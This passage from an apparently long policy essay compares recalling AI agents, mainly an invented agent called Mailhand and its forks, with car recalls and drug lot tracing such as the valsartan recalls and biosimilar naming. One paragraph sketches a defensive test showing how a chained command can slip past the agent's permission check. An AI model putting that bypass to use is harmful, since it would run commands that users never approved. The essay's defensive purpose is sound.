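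This duty wouldn't help with Mailhand itself, because its volunteers give it away and have no buyers to name. The volunteers could invite developers of forks to register for warnings, but a developer who wanted to keep a fork private probably wouldn't sign up.

A public lookup would be easier to build. An owner could enter a package name and version, or the agent could submit its own file hash. A carmaker can answer for every VIN it has issued, but a database of agents would have to return "unknown" for a private fork. If it returned "no recall found", the owner could easily assume the fork was safe.

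Completion rates are harder to copy because they need a known total. If 2,000 installations of Mailhand report their version and 1,800 of them have moved to the repaired one, the developers could publish a rate of 90%. But if another 8,000 installations don't report anything, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. The published figure would still be useful if the developers stated how many installations it covered and didn't present it as a rate for all users.

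NHTSA's recall query may be the most useful part to borrow, because it doesn't require a list of owners. An authority could compare incidents before and after a repair and ask the developer to explain any that continued. The authority would need incident records that give the agent's exact version, which current databases mostly lack.

### Where the comparison breaks down

States can keep a register of cars because drivers need number plates to use public roads, but people can run an agent at home without registering it. Green's proposal relies on owners having to deal with the state again when they renew a registration or transfer a car. An agent's owner may never have to do this, although online services could refuse agents that lack a valid identifier. Drug recalls also lack registered owners and rely partly on lot numbers.

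There is also no factory record of every copy of Mailhand. Each car has its own VIN, but anyone can make more copies of Mailhand by copying a folder, without buying anything or telling anyone. If the folder contains an installation number, all the copies may have the same one.

Cars change after they leave the factory, as the replacement inflators show, but most keep the parts that determine which recalls apply. An agent's owner can change its model, tools and instructions in an afternoon. Waymo's cars are easier to recall partly because passengers can't edit the software. Giving agent developers similar control over their software would speed up repairs, but it would take away much of what people want from open-source software.

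Agents should be easier to recall than cars in one respect, because owners don't have to visit a dealer and a developer can't run out of copies of an update. Many of the delays in the Takata recalls came from problems that software doesn't have. An owner who receives a warning about Mailhand could install the update in minutes, so finding that owner matters more than it would if parts were scarce.

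### Customer records at hosts and model providers

Many agents do have registered users, which is one objection to this comparison. A company that hosts an agent has account records for its customers, and a model provider knows who pays for the model. If most people use agents through such companies, the lack of a public register may not matter much.

This is largely right for hosted agents. A company that runs Mailhand on its own servers is in much the same position as Waymo, and it can also email customers whose data an attacker might have taken. Customers still have to take the company's word that it has fixed the agent.

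A model provider's records are also a good starting point if the fault is in the model. Inkwell could search for every account that used the faulty version of Quill between two dates. Some of these accounts would belong to companies such as the accounting firm, which would have to warn their own customers. If the firm bought access through a reseller, Inkwell would have to warn the reseller, which would then warn the firm.

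The records are much less useful for a fault in the agent framework, because Inkwell may not know which agent a customer uses. It could search requests for Mailhand's standard instructions, but this would mean examining private messages and would miss owners who had rewritten the instructions.

Inkwell could instead email every customer and ask them to check for Mailhand. This would reach many of the right people, but also many who had never heard of the program. After several such emails, customers might stop reading them. It would be better to let customers register the agents they use and choose which warnings to receive, though those who registered would probably be the ones who already kept their software up to date.

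Hosting companies and model providers cannot reach someone who downloads Mailhand and runs it with an open model on their own computer, because that person has no account with them. The developers may not know that the installation exists.

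## Drug lot tracing: valsartan and biological medicines

Drug manufacturers recall medicines by lot number because, unlike carmakers, they have no government register in which to look up who owns a faulty product. A lot, or batch, is the medicine from one production run, which the manufacturer expects to be uniform. If one tablet contains too much of an impurity, the rest of its lot probably does too.

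### Tracing a package back and a lot forward

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), a US law from 2013, requires an identifier on most packages of prescription medicine. Freyr, a consultancy for drug companies, lists the identifier's four parts, which manufacturers print as a two-dimensional barcode. The values in this example are invented.

| Part | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
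| Product code | 00312345678906 | The medicine, its strength, its pack size and the company |
| Serial number | 7KX20419 | One package of that product |
| Lot number | V2207 | The production run |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2028 | The last day on which anyone should use it |

Suppose a pharmacist notices a spelling mistake on this package. The pharmacy sets it aside and asks the manufacturer whether it issued serial number 7KX20419 for this product. If it didn't, the package is probably counterfeit. Even if it did, a counterfeiter may have copied the number from a real package, so investigators also need to know who has bought and sold this one. The pharmacy's records show which wholesaler sold it the package, and the wholesaler's records show where it bought the package. Each company has records only of its own purchases and sales, so investigators work back one sale at a time until they reach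 the manufacturer or a seller who can't account for the package.

A recall runs in the opposite direction. If the manufacturer finds that lot V2207 is too weak, it looks up which wholesalers bought packages from that lot. The wholesalers look up which pharmacies they supplied, and the pharmacies take any remaining packages off their shelves. A wholesaler that hadn't recorded lot numbers would have to warn every pharmacy it had sold the medicine to.

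The wholesaler Cencora handles about a third of US drug distribution. Cencora's Matt Sample told Robinson (2026), in *Q&A*, that the company's distribution centres now record the data on packages coming in and going out. He said the company is still closing gaps, but didn't say what share of packages has complete records.

Tracing under the DSCSA stops at the pharmacy because the law covers sales between companies but not dispensing to patients. US pharmacists often count tablets from a large bottle into a small plain one, leaving the barcode on the large bottle. The pharmacy then knows which patients received the medicine but may not know which lot each patient's tablets came from. The law is also little help with medicines from unlicensed websites, which have no trading records to follow. Sample's current example is counterfeit GLP-1 pills, which imitate popular diabetes and weight-loss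 medicines.

### Which tracing duties apply in December 2026

The rules on exchanging electronic data about each package took effect on 27 November 2023, but many companies weren't ready, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave them more time. According to the FDA, exemptions for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies were due to end during 2025.

| Type of company | End of the exemption |
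|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2027 |

(A repackager buys medicines and sells them in different packs, usually under its own label.)

The exemption for small pharmacies was due to end on 27 November 2026, but in August the FDA extended it by a year (ArentFox Schiff, *A Refill on Relief*, 2026). The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The FDA is using the extra time to assess whether these pharmacies can afford the necessary software and fit it into their work. More than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers answered the FDA's survey, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) by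 NCPA, the trade association for community pharmacists.

Small pharmacies still have to buy from authorised suppliers, set suspect products aside, keep tracing records for six years and answer regulators' requests within two business days, according to *DSCSA Small Dispenser Exemption 2027* (2026) by LSPedia, a company that sells tracing software. The FDA enforces some of these duties. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which couldn't show that it had bought only from authorised suppliers. An investigator can therefore expect electronic package data from large companies, but may find only older kinds of records at a small pharmacy.

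### Valsartan: one ingredient under many labels

Valsartan is a medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure. Several companies that sold it bought the active ingredient from Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceuticals (ZHP) in Linhai, China. In June 2018 regulators began to receive notifications that some ingredients of this type contained nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that probably cause cancer. The impurity in ZHP's valsartan was N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). Spinei (2019) describes the case for the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*.

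The FDA announced the first US recalls on 13 July. It believed that ZHP had introduced the impurity NDMA by changing how it made the ingredient, and that tablets might have contained it for as long as four years. The European review later found that the main chemical cause was a reaction between amines and sodium nitrite, used in making the ingredient, which could form nitrosamines. Spinei's worst-case estimate of the cancer risk assumes that patients took NDMA in ZHP's valsartan from 2012 to 2018, and a related impurity, NDEA, from 2011 to 2015.

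By 18 July there were three US recalls. Teva was recalling tablets sold under the Major and Actavis labels, and Prinston was recalling tablets sold under the Solco label. The FDA told patients to compare the company, product code and lot number on their bottle with a published list.

On 24 July the FDA also published a list of valsartan products that the recalls didn't affect. Three days later it removed five repackagers from this list because they were recalling valsartan or would probably have to. A sixth repackager had been on neither list. Two others sold both recalled valsartan and, possibly, unaffected valsartan, so patients couldn't tell from the name on the label whether their tablets were safe. Brindle, the invented repackaged edition of Mailhand, would cause the same confusion.

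The FDA apparently didn't have a complete list of ZHP's customers either. On 20 August, more than five weeks after the first recalls, it said it had "recently learned" that Torrent also used ZHP's ingredient. Torrent first recalled 14 lots, then recalled all its unexpired valsartan products two days later.

By then the FDA had also asked other makers of valsartan's active ingredient whether their processes could form NDMA. One of them, Hetero Labs in India, used a process similar to ZHP's, and its own tests found too much NDMA, though generally less than in ZHP's ingredient. Camber, which sold Hetero's tablets, recalled some of them in August. Sales records could not have connected these tablets with ZHP, because the link was a similar chemical process. In the same way, a rewrite of Mailhand could have the same faulty permission check without containing any of Mailhand's code.

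Better tests then revealed more impurities. In August the FDA published a method for measuring NDMA. After NDEA turned up in ZHP's products, the agency developed a method that measured both. A third nitrosamine, NMBA, led to another round of recalls in 2019. The table shows how the recalls spread to the related medicines irbesartan and losartan.

| FDA update | Company recalling | Medicine | Ingredient maker | Impurity |
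|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2018 | Teva, Prinston | Valsartan | ZHP | NDMA |
| 9 August 2018 | Camber | Valsartan | Hetero | NDMA |
| 20 August 2018 | Torrent | Valsartan | ZHP | NDMA |
| 30 October 2018 | ScieGen | Irbesartan | Aurobindo | NDEA |
| 9 November 2018 | Sandoz | Losartan | ZHP | NDEA |
| 21 November 2018 | Mylan | Valsartan | Mylan | NDEA |
| 27 November 2018 | Teva | Valsartan | Mylan | NDEA |
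| 20 December 2018 | Torrent | Losartan | Hetero | NDEA |
| 1 March 2019 | Camber | Losartan | Hetero | NMBA |

Some recalls grew greatly after they were first announced. Torrent recalled two lots of losartan in December 2018 and, after five expansions, had recalled 239 lots by September 2019. A patient who checked the recall list only in December 2018 would have missed almost all of them.

On 28 September 2018 the FDA also placed ZHP on import alert, which stopped ZHP's ingredients, and finished medicines made from them, from legally entering the United States. The alert did not remove tablets already in people's homes.

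### Which products stayed on sale

Many valsartan products stayed on sale because their ingredient came from another maker, or because tests found less of the impurity NDMA than the FDA's limit. The FDA published its limits in December 2018. It started from an intake of 96 nanograms of NDMA a day, which would cause about one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over 70 years, and divided this by each medicine's highest daily dose. For valsartan, 96 nanograms in 320 milligrams is 0.3 parts per million. Losartan has a maximum dose of only 100 milligrams, so its limit is 0.96 parts per million. Products that were not recalled could therefore still contain some NDMA.

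The FDA relaxed one limit to prevent a shortage. On 1 March 2019, Torrent and Camber were recalling losartan with more than 0.96 parts per million of NMBA. On 20 March, the FDA said it would let certain manufacturers temporarily sell losartan with up to 9.82 parts per million while they replaced it with clean supplies. It had calculated that six months at the higher level made no meaningful difference to the cancer risk. A lot with 5 parts per million would have been subject to recall in early March but could have stayed on sale at the end of the month.

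Throughout the recalls, the FDA told patients to keep taking their tablets until they had a replacement, because untreated high blood pressure can lead to a heart attack or stroke. The agency estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated valsartan every day for four years, it might cause one extra case of cancer. Spinei's worst case, which assumes longer exposure and both impurities, is 29.5 extra cases per 100,000 people, or about one in 3,400. Doctors would have been unlikely to notice such a small increase in a common disease, so laboratory tests were essential for finding the affected lots.

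The FDA's updates list lots rather than counting tablets or patients. Manufacturers may have found every pharmacy that bought from a recalled lot, but patients had already swallowed many of the tablets, and the updates don't show what share of the unused tablets came back. The Takata figures, though incomplete, at least give some idea of how many faulty parts remained in use.

### Biological medicines and their near-copies

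Side-effect reports matter more for biological medicines, which are made using living cells. Small differences between lots are normal, and a change in the manufacturing process can make a medicine more likely to provoke the patient's immune system. A biosimilar is another company's near-copy of a biological medicine. That company doesn't have access to the original manufacturer's process, so it has to develop its own, just as a programmer who rewrites software has to write new code.

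One well-known case involved Eprex, a brand of epoetin alfa, a medicine for anaemia. After the manufacturer changed the formulation, some patients stopped making red blood cells. Vermeer, Straus and colleagues (2013) reported more than 200 cases in *Traceability of Biopharmaceuticals in Spontaneous Reporting Systems*. Although only three medicines of this type were on the market, according to *Biosimilars 101*, identifying the one responsible was slow and difficult.

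A report needs the brand name to distinguish Eprex from a competitor's product, and the lot number to distinguish Eprex made before the change from Eprex made after it. Under European law, reports about biological medicines should therefore include both. *WHO informal consultation on revision of guidelines* records that experts at a 2021 World Health Organization meeting agreed that reports should also give the generic name, the manufacturer and the country of origin.

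A brand name alone can mislead because one product may have several. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* describes a synthetic copy of the bone medicine teriparatide that went through 11 European approval procedures, each with its own brand name, so reports about it could end up under 11 names. The European requirement to give the brand name and lot number doesn't apply to this copy because it is synthetic.

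### The dispute over name suffixes

Unlike Europe, the FDA adds a suffix to the generic name of each newly licensed biological medicine. Under guidance from 2017, the suffix is a hyphen and four meaningless lower-case letters. Infliximab-dyyb, for example, is a biosimilar of infliximab, a medicine for arthritis and bowel disease. The original has no suffix because it was already on the market, and in 2019 the FDA proposed to leave such names unchanged.

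Supporters of suffixes, including many makers of original medicines, argue that a suffix will identify the product even when a doctor reports only the generic name. They also expect fewer accidental switches at the pharmacy. Makers of biosimilars and many pharmacists object that people won't remember random letters. They also worry that a suffix on the copy but not on the original makes the copy look inferior, which could discourage doctors from prescribing it and keep prices high.

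How much a suffix could help depends on how often reports already identify the product. Vermeer and colleagues looked at European reports about medicines that had a biosimilar, and could identify the product in 96.2% of cases where the reporter suspected the medicine of causing the reaction. Klein, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *The UK BIO-TRAC Study*, found a brand name in only 56% of comparable British reports. They suggest the figures differ because the European database includes reports from manufacturers, who know their own brands, while their study covered only reports sent directly by patients and health professionals. Suffixes would therefore probably add little to European reports overall, but could improve direct reports more, if people who leave out the brand name would remember the suffix.

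A suffix doesn't identify the lot. Of the suspected medicines that Vermeer and colleagues examined for this comparison, only 5.3% had both an identifiable product name and a lot number.

### How often people report the lot number

Vermeer and colleagues analysed more than two million side-effect reports from 2004 to 2010 in each of two databases, run by the FDA and the EMA. The US database had lot numbers for 24.0% of suspected biological medicines, and the European one for 21.1%. For ordinary chemical medicines, such as valsartan, the figures were 7.4% and 3.6%. The researchers removed entries such as "unknown" but accepted any other text in the lot number field, so some of the lot numbers they counted may have been wrong.

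| Who reported the biological medicine | Lot number given, US | Lot number given, Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and other consumers | 36.3% | 40.7% |
| Pharmacists | 23.0% | 19.0% |
| Other health professionals | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Physicians | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Lawyers | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Consumers gave lot numbers more often than physicians did, probably because they often had the package. They gave one in 36% to 47% of cases for insulin, which people usually inject at home, but in only 1% to 8% for cancer antibodies, which hospitals usually administer.

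Klein and colleagues studied 6,108 British reports of suspected reactions to biological medicines from 2009 to 2017. Of the suspected medicines, 38% had an identifiable brand name and 15% had a lot number. The share with a lot number fell from 54% when the reaction began within a day to less than 3% when it began after more than a year. By then the package is usually gone, and reporters may also be less likely to suspect a bad lot.

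Asking for the lot number helped only slightly. In 2013 the British regulator added an automatic prompt to its online form, and the share of reports with a lot number rose from 11% in 2012 to 17%. Some of that increase may be due to a new law requiring this information, which took effect in August 2012.

Routine recording seems to matter more. Hospitals have to mix some biological medicines before use, and standards for this work require staff to record the lot number. Reports about these medicines included it in 26% of cases, compared with 8% for ready-to-use medicines. The two groups contain different medicines, so recording may not explain the whole gap. About three-quarters of the reports about mixed medicines still lacked the lot number, even though staff should have recorded it. *Traceability of biologicals* calls reporting systems the most vulnerable link in tracing because people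 transfer the data by hand.

These gaps can hide a bad lot. Suppose a lot causes ten reactions that doctors report, and investigators will notice the problem only if at least two reports give its number. If each report has a 15% chance of including the number, investigators have only a 46% chance of noticing. At 54%, the rate for reactions within a day, the chance rises above 99%. (This assumes that the reporters act independently.)

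### Where a program resembles a lot

The software equivalent of a lot is a build, the program that developers produce from one version of the source code. A build is even more uniform than a lot because every exact copy has the same bytes, so if one exact copy of Mailhand 1.4 has the faulty permission check, they all do.

Agent releases resemble drug lots less after delivery. Tablets age, but their owners don't modify them. Owners of Mailhand 1.4 can modify their copies, so two of them may soon have quite different agents.

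A drug lot also starts with a known number of packages and shrinks as patients use them, and nobody should use the rest after the expiry date. Torrent and Mylan could therefore limit their valsartan recalls to unexpired lots. Old software has no such limit, and people were still downloading tokio-tar, the abandoned library with the archive flaw, more than two years after its last release. Developers could give each release of an agent an expiry date, after which it would warn its owner to update. The warning would reach the owners of some forgotten copies, but a fork's developers could remove the date.

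Serial numbers work partly because packages are hard to duplicate. If two pharmacies hold packages with the same product code and serial number, at least one is probably counterfeit. But two copies of Mailhand with the same installation number may both be genuine.

A shared drug ingredient is a good comparison for a shared library or model. Like ZHP, Inkwell, which sells access to the invented model Quill, could list its business customers, but the developers of an open-source library have no such list. The Torrent case suggests that even a short commercial supply chain can take weeks to reconstruct.

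NDMA contamination also resembles a fault in a model because both vary in degree. Every model will occasionally follow a harmful instruction, so Inkwell or a regulator would have to set a limit, such as one failure in 100 standard tests, before deciding which versions to recall. The losartan case shows why a notice should state the limit and its date. Mailhand's permission check needs no such limit because it either examines the whole line or doesn't.

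### What agent recalls could borrow from drug recalls

A laboratory can find NDMA in a tablet whatever the label says. Mailhand's developers could publish a similar test for the permission check. It would send the check a line containing a harmless command followed by one that only creates an empty file. If the file appears without a request for permission, the agent has the fault, whether it is called Mailhand, Ledgerhand or Brindle. The test should bypass the model and go straight to the permission check, because the model might refuse the command and hide the fault. The developers should publish the test only once a fix is available, since it would show attackers how to exploit the check.

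Lists of affected and unaffected products, like the FDA's, would be useful for agents too, with a third list for products that nobody has checked. Without the third list, developers may put repackaged editions on the unaffected list too early, as happened with the five repackagers.

Suffixes could make forks easier to find. If the accounting firm had named its fork "mailhand-ledger", a search for Mailhand would probably have found it, and the firm could still have used its own brand in advertising. The firm might object, as makers of biosimilars have, that the name made its product look second-rate. The FDA can require a suffix when it licenses a medicine, but nobody licenses the names of forks. A package registry could ask for the parent's name when someone uploads a fork, though this wouldn't cover private copies.

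### What automatic capture would change

The drug studies suggest that adding a version field to an incident report form may not be enough to collect version numbers. Doctors are trained and have a printed lot number to copy, yet most of their reports still omit it. An agent's owner may have to find separate version numbers for the framework, the model and each tool.

Vermeer et al. and Klein et al. both see barcodes as part of the solution. If a nurse scanned a medicine before giving it, the lot number would go into the patient's record, where it would be available for a report. This would largely solve the problem of the discarded package, but only if the barcode on each dose includes the lot number and the hospital's computers can send the data to the regulator. Klein et al. found that many hospitals still kept these records on paper.

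An agent is easier to equip for tracing than a hospital because it can record its own parts without a scanner. It should do so whenever it acts, not only when someone files a report. Suppose Ledgerhand 2.3 sends a client's invoices to a stranger in March, and the firm discovers this in June, after updating to version 2.4. If the program fills in the report with its current version, the report will wrongly identify the repaired release as the source. A record made in March would identify version 2.3 and the model that handled the request.

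Automatic capture would still miss some reports. The client whose invoices went astray may be the first to complain, and has no access to Ledgerhand's records. Ledgerhand could put a short reference number in every email it sends. The client could then copy the number into the report, and the firm could match it to its log. Outsiders could learn nothing about the software from the number, but the firm would have to keep the log and be willing to check it.
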